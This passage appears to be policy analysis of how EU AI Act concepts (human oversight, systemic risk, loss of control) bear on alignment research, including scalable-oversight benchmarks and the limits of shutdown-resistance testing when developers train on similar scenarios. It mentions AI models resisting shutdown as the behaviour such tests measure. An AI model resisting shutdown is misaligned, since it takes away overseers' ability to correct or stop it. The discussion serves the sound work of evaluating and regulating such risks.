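*Human oversight* in the AI Act is easily confused with *scalable oversight*, which is alignment researchers' term for the harder problem of supervising a model whose work is too difficult for people to judge. The Act's stop button and warning about automation bias do little to solve that problem. The legal concept could distort alignment research if funders confused the two, although there is no evidence yet that they have.

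Alignment researchers had no good measure of scalable oversight either, so a legal definition can hardly have displaced one. They often used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these correlated with general capability at 78% and 89%.

The concept of *systemic risk* mainly determines which developers have duties, so it probably has little direct effect on alignment research, good or bad. The specific risks that the Code of Practice lists under that concept are more likely to affect the research.

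*Loss of control* is the concept most useful to alignment researchers, because regulators now need a way to measure it. It is also the concept most exposed to the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found. Suppose a developer reports that its model resisted shutdown in none of 1,000 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and the developer had not trained on similar ones, the result would give 95% confidence that the model resists shutdown in fewer than about 0.3% of scenarios of the same kind. That bound would not apply to other kinds of situation, and if the developer did train on similar scenarios, the result would be weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

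The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking developers what they trained the model on as well as how it scored, and by having independent evaluators write new scenarios for each model. Whether it does this may affect alignment research more than the law's definition of the risk. There is not yet a public record of what evidence the Office accepts.
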